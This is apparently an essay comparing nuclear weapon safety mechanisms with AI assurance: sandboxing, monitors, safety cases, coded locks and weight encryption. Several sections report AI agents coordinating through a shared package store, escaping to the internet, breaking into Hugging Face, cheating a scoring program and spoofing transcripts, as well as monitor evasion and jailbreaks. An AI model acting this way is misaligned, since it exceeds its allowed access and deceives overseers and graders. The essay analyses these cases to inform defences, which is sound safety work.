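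The test also differed from ordinary use. Some prompts contained errors that made an agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although AISI saw similar behaviour in runs without those errors. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

The absence of serious harm in 122 runs offers little reassurance, because by the rule of three it shows only that the chance of such harm is probably below 2.5% per run under those conditions. AISI writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance, not a technical barrier. The runs are strong evidence that a frontier model can try to deceive real people without anyone asking it to, but they don't reliably show how often this happens among the models that the public uses.

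OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff to try to get closer to ordinary use. Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. That ratio is useful for choosing between the two models, but it cannot show whether either is safe enough. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its difficult safety questions do not represent average traffic, and that a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

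### Attackers and new versions

A fixed probability makes most sense when the source of danger does not react to the safeguard. Lightning does not study a strong link and try again with a better pattern. People who want to misuse a model do, and the chance that they succeed depends on how long they keep trying:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past the model's training, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 5,000 has a 99% chance. In some of its reported results, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt within an attacker's budget.

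Even this formula is too simple, because attackers learn from failed attempts. Once somebody finds a prompt that works, others can copy it, and it may work nearly every time until the developer responds. A strong link locks permanently after one wrong pattern, but a public model that locked permanently after one suspicious question would be useless to everyone else. A banned user may also be able to open another account. A limit for misuse would therefore have to specify the attacker's skill, time and money as well as the model.

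Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it detects signs that its surroundings are not real. AISI considers this simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results. OpenAI's safety report on the next release, which thezvi quotes, found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Engineers can apply laboratory results for a weak link to a burning bomber because the link melts at the same temperature in both. If a model can distinguish tests from real work, more test runs would only measure its behavior in tests more precisely.

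New model versions can make a good measurement obsolete within months. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team responded to the attack and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the simulation was easier in some respects than a well-defended company. Still, the improvement between versions is too large to dismiss, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis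 from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

The same model can also appear more capable when testers let it use more computing power. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A capability threshold is easier to apply than a risk threshold but has some of the same weakness, because a model could fall below the threshold when tested with little computing power and above it when tested with more.

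AI developers can copy a model as often as they like, so they could conceivably complete the 3 million clean runs needed to support a rate of one in a million, whereas weapon designers could never have crashed 3 million warheads. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of about $168 and a median length of 15.4 hours. At those rates, 3 million runs would cost roughly $500 million, and about 26,000 copies working without a break could finish them in 75 days, the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the result would apply only to one version of the model in one simulated network, and the developer would have released the next version by the time the result was ready.

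## Isolation and independent safeguards in AI systems

Each of the four ENDS principles has a possible counterpart in AI systems. AI developers already practise isolation, along with parts of incompatibility and inoperability. They also aim for independence, but it is much harder to show that they have achieved it.

| Principle | In a weapon | In an AI system | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
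| Isolation | Metal barrier around the firing parts | Restricted network and tools | In use, with known breaches |
| Incompatibility | Strong link that opens to one pattern | Risky actions need a signal the model cannot produce | Partly in use |
| Inoperability | Weak link that melts first | Model loses the power to act when its safeguards fail | Stop on command in use; automatic stop proposed |
| Independence | Separate links with different patterns | Layers that share no weakness | A stated aim |

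### Isolation and the Hugging Face incident

Like a weapon's barrier, an AI agent's sandbox (an isolated computing environment) needs an opening so the agent can do useful work. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes sandboxes that ran each test separately. Many had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from an internal package store. OpenAI wanted the store to supply packages without giving agents a way out of the sandbox.

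The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such work in its public products to see the models' full ability. Isolation therefore had to provide much of the protection that other safeguards would normally help provide.

During training runs in May 2026, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the package store, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had intended to work alone. By late May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and by early July agents had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July. Within two days, agents had built a new message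 board and reached the internet through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the forbidden channel. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents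 exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack.

The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal answers, while noze's summary describes an attempt to understand how the scorer worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the outside investigation to cover only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier warnings.

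Those warnings matter because a monitoring tool had worked. On 27 June it alerted staff to suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test that was using the store as a message board. Human judgment failed as a safeguard when the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Impossible tasks put further pressure on the barrier because an agent that could not succeed by the intended route kept looking for another. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one.

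The leak also changed the model behind the barrier, whereas a leaky barrier in a nuclear weapon doesn't change the lightning it is meant to block. The research model responsible for most of the attack had trained while the first message board and internet route were open. Some of its training tasks rewarded answers obtained by cheating, and OpenAI found that the model cheated and probed its surroundings more as training went on.

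### A second escape, found sooner

OpenAI shut down the research model and began rebuilding its test environment. Risky code now has to run inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers, behind two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole computing cluster. OpenAI also removed vulnerable shared services. By November, the company had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access and should not rely on sandboxing alone (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

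In the meantime, the barrier had failed again on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. But detection was much faster this time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, about 11 days had passed between the agents' renewed internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack.

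OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the September result, because the engineers already knew what the monitors had to catch.

### Signals a model cannot produce

An AI agent's equivalent of a strong link's pattern is an approval that the agent needs before a risky action and cannot write, guess or find for itself. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions, then blocks a risky one or asks the user to confirm it. Confirmation through a channel that the agent cannot reach comes close to incompatibility. A typed "yes" in the conversation is much weaker, since models produce text and can misread it.

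The July incident shows why ordinary passwords often fail this test. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package store. The agents also found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and eventually created their own administrator credentials. This was like storing the arming pattern inside the weapon, along with the equipment for making new ones. OpenAI has since removed the shared credential from new research work and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that remain active when nobody needs them.

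A developer also has to know in advance which actions need the signal. A weapon has only one such action, but an agent can do harm through a long series of steps that each look routine.

### Losing the power to act

IT之家 reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" system can now halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command, and that it works from the servers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research team to build its own switch. However, someone must give the command, whereas a weak link in a nuclear weapon melts in a fire without human action.

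A September proposal from OpenAI is closer to a weak link. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The run would then pause even if the employee responsible were absent or distracted, but only if a monitor had first raised the alert.

A fuller equivalent would let the model run only while its monitors kept sending an all-clear, so the model would stop if a monitor crashed or lost its connection. This would not help if the model had fooled its monitors, because they would keep sending the all-clear. It would also halt legitimate work whenever a monitor broke down, much as a weak link that fails early makes a weapon a dud.

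Monitoring takes computing power even when nothing goes wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors. Classifiers check a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.

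### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The reasoning is the model's chain of thought, which it writes out before it answers or acts. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing its plan down.

In the July incident, the models were very open about their attempts to deceive the scoring system, which helped OpenAI reconstruct what had happened. That openness may not last. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI found monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. OpenAI has proposed industry-wide capability limits and wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on monitorability.

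The comparison with ENDS has a serious weakness. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning may become less reliable as the model becomes more dangerous, whereas a weak link melts at the same temperature regardless of the warhead's size.

If the program that grades a model's work during training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to omit that reasoning and still misbehave. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the chain of thought. Monitors can still read it, but the model gets no direct reward for making it look innocent.

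### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

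The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main recommendations:

- Alignment training should teach a model to act as people intend. Developers should clean up faulty tasks, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and set a limit on signs that the model recognises tests, beyond which training cannot continue.
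- For containment, they should attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model still in training, and also test every service the model could reach.
- Monitoring should catch nearly all misaligned actions as they happen, alert a person on duty and pause the run before it causes harm. Developers should keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter.

Several of these recommendations address faults that contributed to the July attack, including impossible tasks, a vulnerable shared service and an alert that did not stop the test. They also require a safety argument earlier than most safety cases, which concern a product about to enter use. Both the July and September escapes involved models that OpenAI was still training or testing. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for the model's later use.

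OpenAI also wants several senior managers to review each case, any of whom could veto the run, just as any one open switch in a series breaks the circuit. But the managers work for the same company and face the same commercial pressure, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Nuclear surety, by contrast, requires two government departments to form separate judgments.

### Safeguards that miss the same things

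After the July attack, OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. It also reported preliminary results for two safeguards used in its products but not in the July tests. The first, the standard instructions and software for Codex, reduced the models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. The second, a reviewer model, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.

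Multiplying these results gives the combined failure rate only if the two safeguards fail independently. Suppose the instructions let through 1% of attacks and the reviewer misses 10% of dangerous actions. If these failures were independent, one attack in 1,000 would get past both. But the attacks that get past the instructions may be the ones in which the agent's reasoning makes the action look permitted, and a reviewer trained on similar material may accept the same reasoning. If the reviewer misses half of those, one attack in 200 gets past both safeguards, five times as many. The useful measurement is therefore how often the reviewer misses attacks that have already got past the instructions.

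There is good reason to expect a model and the model reviewing it to share some errors. Knight and Leveson found far more shared errors among separately written programs than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Models from one company are likely to have more in common than those programs did, including training data, methods and sometimes a common earlier model. Using another company's model as the reviewer would remove some of these common causes, but both companies may still have trained on much of the same public text.

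Safeguards can also share equipment. For example, a reviewer model and an automated investigator may both rely on the same record of what an agent did. If that record is false, adding more reviewers who read it does not help. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined in METR's investigation were spoofed. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. If that is right, keeping those logs out of the agents' reach protected the safeguards.

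The July incident also showed that using a different model doesn't guarantee separation. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used it to regain administrator control.

OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to attack its training environment. A similar model is a useful tester because it is likely to look for gaps in the same places as the model being contained. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists the testers' findings under three headings: escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet and communicating between isolated tasks. Engineers can close each gap the testers find. But the next model may be more capable than its testers, so a test that finds no gaps is evidence only that the barrier can contain the current generation.

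### Simple guards around a complex system

Engineers can avoid some of this overlap by building safeguards that are not AI models. Traditionally, engineers must understand a critical component almost completely. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider this infeasible for a system that learned its behaviour in training. They propose trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards, at least some of which engineers can design and check by conventional methods. The alternative "trustworthiness" approach tries to assure the AI component itself, and they accept that most real systems will need some of both.

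A simple guard is easier to assure because engineers can combine tests with an understanding of its design. Without that understanding, 1,000 hours of testing without failure gives only even odds of another 1,000 hours without failure. If engineers already have strong reasons to believe that the design has no dangerous faults, Bloomfield and Rushby say, the same test can support confidence in about 10,000 more hours. A developer could also build up the evidence in stages. If all copies of the guard together would run for 100,000 hours in the first year of service, the developer would need 10,000 hours of testing without failure, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. The first year's record would then help support confidence in the second year. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that this approach may not work for AI components, because nobody has the necessary prior understanding of them.

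Two years before the July incident, they also described a check that bears directly on it. Engineers must show that any part of a system that does not come from its requirements cannot cause unacceptable harm. Their example is a software library that must be installed whole even though the program needs only a few of its functions. Similarly, the agents needed OpenAI's package store to install software, but it could also hold files, pass requests to other systems and run added programs. A service that could only deliver approved packages would have given the agents far fewer functions to use.

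This approach is harder to apply when the guard's decision depends on interpreting the situation. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a self-driving car, a simple program can calculate a safe braking distance, but it needs the positions of other vehicles, which the car finds with AI. A guard on an AI agent has the same problem. Conventional software can block every network address that is not on a list, but deciding whether an email reveals a trade secret, or whether a user's instructions allowed a login, requires a judgment about meaning. In practice, this usually requires another AI model.

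For guards that contain AI, Bloomfield and Rushby look at ways to reduce the trust placed in that AI, such as using diverse components or restricting the system to narrow, well-defined conditions. Narrow conditions suit a warehouse robot better than a general-purpose agent, which is valuable because it can do many kinds of work. Simple guards therefore work best at the edges of a system, where they can limit what an agent can reach, spend or delete without interpreting what it is doing.

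### A hazard that searches

The main difference between nuclear weapon surety and AI assurance is that a capable AI agent may look for gaps in a barrier, whereas a fire does not. Like a human attacker, an agent trying to finish a task can test one route after another and remember which ones worked, so the size of a gap matters less than whether the agent can find it.

Communication between agents makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way out. If the agents are isolated from one another, about six will escape. But there is a 99.8% chance that at least one will succeed, and if it can tell the others how, all 1,200 can escape. Separating agents from each other is therefore as important as separating them from the internet. In July, both kinds of isolation failed through the same service.

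A second layer adds less protection against an agent that searches for a way through than against an accident. An accident has to defeat every layer in one event, but an agent may be able to pass the first layer, stay there and then work on the second. Suppose an agent has one chance in 100 of passing each layer on any attempt. It would need 10,000 attempts on average to pass both at once, but only 200 to pass them one after the other. OpenAI writes that several independent controls would force a group of agents to "simultaneously circumvent the full suite", but agents that can keep their progress don't have to pass every control at once. The agents in July advanced over several days, keeping what they gained at each step.

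Quickly detecting an agent and removing it before it passes the next layer can restore much of the lost protection. But engineers also have to close the gap it used, or another agent could get through at once. Even closing the gap may gain little time, since in July agents found a new route within days of OpenAI's repairs.

Physical disconnection would come closest to the barrier in a nuclear weapon. If no cable or radio link connects a training cluster to the outside world, a model has no network route out, however capable it is. OpenAI's perimeter appears to depend largely on software and settings, and the September escape came through a wrong setting. However, physical disconnection would protect the outside world only during training and testing, because many released agents need the internet to do their jobs. OpenAI writes that after release it relies more on alignment and on controls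 around the model, which are harder to assure than physical disconnection.

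## Permissive action links and locks on AI models

A strong link keeps stray electricity out of a nuclear weapon's firing parts, but it does much less to stop someone who has the weapon and wants to detonate it, such as a thief, a soldier in an allied army or an American officer acting alone. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock designed for this threat. Nobody can arm or launch the weapon without entering a code, which people higher in the chain of command are supposed to keep separate from the weapon.

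A strong link's pattern only has to be one that an accident will not produce, so it would still work if everyone knew it. A PAL code, however, has to be secret, because a person can read a manual, copy a number or try one combination after another.

In October 1961, Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* warned that measures against careless mistakes might work less well against someone who wanted a detonation. It recommended serious consideration of coded controls for all weapons on ready alert and all those stationed with foreign forces. Sandia's engineers doubted that any lock could stop a thief with unlimited skill and equipment, but thought it could delay one long enough for others to intervene. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) likewise describes PALs as a way to "delay" unauthorised use.

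### Weapons stationed with allies

By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons across Europe with both its own forces and those of its NATO allies. American custodians kept formal control of the weapons assigned to allies, but President Kennedy wondered whether the arrangement was legal. According to the National Security Archive, American officials wanted permissive action links to guard against an ally seizing a weapon or a "psychotic" trying to fire one. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to install the locks.

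Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in a memo of 29 May 1962, which accompanies the president's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four possible aims for a lock, in order of difficulty. The easiest was to stop one disturbed individual, which existing measures already did in part. A lock could also meet the legal and political requirements for American control, or prevent American and allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle. The hardest aim was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought this would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

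Eight days later Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, choosing the broadest of Wiesner's five options. That option covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands in Europe, whether American or allied forces held it, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Wiesner estimated in his memo that the work would cost about $23 million and that installation would finish in August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

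### From combination locks to coded switches

The first locks were simple. Bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so technicians would fit an ordinary combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, crews would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. The programme had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon that might be deployed close to the front.

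Wiesner expected the locks to have no effect on the weapons' inherent reliability, but a weapon would not work if its number failed to arrive. He called this a problem of communication and management. Any level of command could hold the number, and in an emergency the president could release it to the American custodian in the field. Doing so would restore the earlier level of readiness, but also the earlier level of control. How much protection a lock provided therefore depended on who had the number.

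Later PALs use longer codes and limit the number of wrong attempts. A thief who can try one code every ten seconds would need about 28 hours to try all 10,000 four-digit codes, and 116 days to try all six-digit codes. If the lock also shuts down after ten wrong attempts, the thief has one chance in 100,000 of guessing a six-digit code.

Most modern American PALs include a switch that accepts more than one code, according to the Department of Defense handbook. Some weapons also have features that come close to Wiesner's fourth aim. A command disablement system lets people make a warhead inoperable without violence, for example if attackers are about to overrun a base. An active protection system detects tampering and automatically damages critical parts.

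Sandia's engineers saw a danger in central control from the start. If one system could unlock or disable a large share of the arsenal, an enemy who interfered with that system might disable that share. Commanders who doubted that the codes would reach them in a war were being reasonable, even if independence also suited them. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes strict civilian control as a third demand on nuclear forces, alongside "always" and "never", that sometimes worsened the conflict between those two.

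### The dispute over eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. A separate coded system controlled their launch and served much the same purpose as a PAL. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the Minuteman code to eight zeros. He believed its commanders worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one.

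When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true, the military replied that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

In response, Blair (2015) cited a 1973 technical manual that gave 00000000 as the normal setting of the switches on the panel that unlocked the missiles. The launch checklist had a step for a crew member to turn the unlocking switch but none for entering a code. A revised checklist from 1978 included that step. Blair also quotes the official 1977 history of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles. It describes a programme to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the unlocking code from them, so that the code would instead arrive with the launch order.

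The two sides may partly be arguing about words. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the rest of the system, so the zeros on the panel may not have been the code that the equipment sent. The denial would then be technically correct. But it matters more that, until 1977, the crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles, according to the command's own history as Blair quotes it. The lock was therefore no technical obstacle to a crew that had decided to launch without orders, whatever the code was.

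The change came about because the Air Force wanted to save money by employing fewer crews and to let one crew member sleep during a shift. This arrangement weakened the rule requiring two people to watch each other, and the new code was meant to make up for that.

### Submarines without PALs

The US Navy held out longer. Mel Lyman, a retired captain, explains in an article for the Naval Submarine League that American missile submarines had no PAL system. Submariners argued that a launch was so complicated, and needed so many people, that a lock would be redundant. (War on the Rocks reports that some submarine warheads do have PALs, but that technicians unlock them before fitting them to the missile. On either account, a PAL does not protect a missile on patrol.)

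In 1992 a commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, recommended locking one critical component in a safe on board and sending the combination with the launch order. The Navy chose to lock up the captain's key, and the system came into full use on 1 October 1997. It had to work without delaying a launch or lengthening the order. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and unlocking either one opens the safe, so one jammed lock cannot prevent a launch.

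Lyman writes that the commission rejected the risk of a rogue crew as a reason for the change. The main benefit was to give a captain better evidence that an order was real. The order already contained a value that had to match a sealed one on board. With the change, it would also have to include the right combination. Someone trying to send a false order would need both values, which different organisations create and distribute by separate routes.

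British submarines still rely on their crews instead of PALs. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw British nuclear policy, explains why in *United Kingdom* (2019), a report on the country's nuclear command system. Every new prime minister writes a letter to each submarine commander with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. A lock whose code existed only in London would make those letters useless, so the submarines sail with all the information they need to launch. Two officers other than the captain check any order that arrives.

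The British government was slow to discuss whether its submarines had coded locks, and in 1995 a minister told Parliament that he would not comment on it in detail (UK Parliament, 1995). After the BBC reported that a commander could, in theory, launch without a code from the prime minister, the defence ministry defended its arrangements (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007). A forum copy of the BBC report, HarpGamer's *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, quotes the Royal Navy's old argument that it would be "invidious" to suggest its officers might defy clear orders.

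Pride probably contributed to that argument, but Gower's reason is stronger. A small country that could lose its whole government in one attack has more to fear from a missing code than the United States does. But without such codes, Britain depends entirely on procedure and its officers' character to prevent an unauthorised launch at sea.

### Mistaken and unlawful orders

A PAL checks for the right code, so it cannot stop a mistaken or unlawful order from someone with launch authority. The American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) explains that the order includes the unlock codes and goes directly to the crews who will carry it out. The defense secretary and other senior officials have no formal role in confirming the order and are poorly placed to stop it.

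An authorised person who is neither malicious nor unstable could still order a launch in error. Blair (2018) warns that a president told of an incoming attack could be rushed into retaliating against a false alarm. Stronger codes would not prevent this, because the president would be authorised to give the order.

### Four kinds of lock for AI

An AI model has no arming circuit, but its owner can lock the model itself, the chips it runs on or some of its abilities.

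| Lock | What it locks | Who holds the key | Maturity in 2026 | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | The file that contains the model | Developer or cloud company | Main components on sale | Stolen keys, flaws in the chip, insiders |
| Controls built into chips | Computing power | Chip maker, perhaps on a government's instructions | Mostly proposals | Tampering by the owner, older chips without the controls |
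| Expiring licences | A chip or model after a set date | Whoever issues the licences | Common in ordinary software, mostly proposed for AI chips | Stolen signing key, failure of the licensing service |
| Tiered access | Selected abilities | Developer | In use | Stolen accounts, jailbreaks, approved users with bad intentions |

Encrypted weights are the closest match to a PAL. A model's weights are its parameters, and anyone who has the weights file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Encryption makes the file useless without a key, which the developer's server releases only after verifying the chip and its software. For this check, the chip uses a secret number built in by its manufacturer to sign a description of the software it is running. If the signature is genuine and the software is on an approved list, the server sends the key in a form that only that chip can read. The chip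 then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that is meant to be hidden from the computer's operator.

Chip makers already sell hardware with such protected areas, mainly to customers who want to keep their data private from a cloud company. Outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly AI developers use it for their own most capable models. The protection is better than a PAL in one respect, because a thief who can't unlock a warhead still has its plutonium, while a well-encrypted file is useless without the key.

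An attacker would therefore target the key, or the people and accounts that can approve a new machine. OpenAI's agents similarly targeted credentials during the Hugging Face incident. If an intruder could add machines to the approved list, the encryption would not protect the model, even if it worked perfectly.

### Locks on chips and licences

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip that monitor or limit how its owner uses it. For example, a chip might report its approximate location or be unable to join a very large cluster without permission. These features would control computing power, so they could apply to every model that needs such chips, including models whose developers have no interest in safety. Governments that restrict chip exports have reason to want them.

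The main weakness is that the chip's owner may also be the adversary. Guards protect a nuclear weapon, so a PAL only has to delay a thief until they respond. A company or government that has bought a chip can spend years trying to defeat the lock in private, and nobody will come to take the chip back. Chips sold before the feature existed would also remain in use.

A licence that expires reduces this problem by making the chip lock itself again. The chip works until a certain date, or for a certain amount of computation, and then needs a new licence. The issuer signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip holds only a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. Someone who opened the chip and read everything in it would still be unable to write a licence. (In a talk called *Permissive Action Links, Nuclear Weapons*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin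 discussed reports that PALs were connected with the early history of this kind of cryptography.)

Choosing the length of the licence involves a familiar trade-off between disabling stolen chips quickly and keeping legitimate ones running. If each licence lasts 30 days, a stolen chip will keep working for about 15 days on average. Two-day licences would cut that to one day, but a licensing service failure over a long weekend could then shut down hospitals and banks too. The issuer, or anyone who broke into its systems, could also deliberately switch off a large part of another country's computing. This risk is similar to the one Sandia warned about in 1961 when it discussed central control, and it gives foreign buyers a good reason to refuse such chips.

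Expiring licences also work poorly for users who must operate without a connection. A navy running a model on a submerged submarine would have the same difficulty as Britain with its missiles, and would probably want everything needed to run the model on board.

### Tiered access to GPT-6 Astra

In practice, AI companies rely on tiered access to lock their models. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-6 Astra on servers it controls and decides what each customer may do with the model. This arrangement let OpenAI reserve Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a first group of testers.

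Keeping that group small lowers the chance that an approved account will fall into the wrong hands. Suppose each account has a one in 1,000 chance per year of doing so, through theft or because OpenAI approved the wrong person. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 5% with 50 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. A company that wants many defenders to benefit must therefore expect some misuse from approved accounts and watch for it.

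Tiered access has a weakness that a PAL does not. The same model answers both kinds of customer, so the restriction depends partly on a model or filter recognising forbidden requests, and a jailbreak can get past it without a password. A PAL checks only whether the code is correct, so clever wording cannot get past it.

The other weakness is that access usually lasts a long time. The code for a nuclear weapon comes with a particular order, whereas an approved security tester may be able to use the model for months against any target. OpenAI or another developer could come closer to a PAL by tying approval to a specific task. A tester would show that a company had agreed to a test of its network, and the access would work only on that network during the agreed week. This would take more staff and annoy some customers, but it would make a stolen account much less useful.

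Even then, the lock would not prevent misuse by an authorized user, a problem that no PAL solves. A government agency with full approval could use the model for an unlawful attack, because the lock would accept its request as valid.

### A lock that is open all day

A PAL stays locked for almost the whole life of a weapon, but a commercial AI model is in constant use, so the machines that run it always need access to its key. In this respect the model is more like a Minuteman missile before 1977, when the unlocking code was kept in the launch centre. Encryption protects the model's weights in storage or on their way to a data centre, but it gives them little protection once an approved machine has unlocked them to run the model.

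The larger difference is that a model can be copied. If someone steals a warhead, its owner will probably notice that it is missing and can send troops to recover it. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn of the theft. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Recovering that drive would not help if the thief had made another copy.

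In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had controlled who received the weights but had no technical control over what recipients did with them.

Some companies deliberately publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders study the models, adapt them and run them privately. The developer can later take down its own download page, but it cannot disable the copies that other people have, so published models have no equivalent of command disablement. Users can also train a published model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publishing weights is therefore more like giving away a weapon with its code than moving it to an allied base. Because publication cannot be reversed, a developer has to judge the model's abilities before release.

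Controls on chips would still have some effect on stolen or published models, since the largest ones need a lot of hardware. But this lock gets weaker as chips improve and developers find ways to run similar models on cheaper machines.

### Who should hold the codes

The people who build American nuclear weapons, including the laboratories that design the locks, do not decide when to unlock them. For Minuteman missiles, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the enabling and launch codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, and only the president can order their use. With a frontier model, one company usually designs the lock, holds the keys, approves the users and earns money from each approval.

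Giving a government all the keys would remove the commercial motive, but officials could not approve millions of ordinary requests a day. The government might also want the restricted abilities for itself, and with no other key holder, nobody could refuse it. Nuclear command already has this weakness, and it would make little sense to copy it when adapting PALs to AI.

Splitting the key is better for some decisions. Cryptographers can divide a key so that a chosen number of holders must cooperate to use it. Suppose each holder is unreachable 1% of the time and has a 1% chance of wrongly agreeing or having its share stolen, and that the holders fail independently.

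| Arrangement | Stays locked when it should open | Opens when it should stay locked |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two holders, both needed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three holders, any two needed | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |

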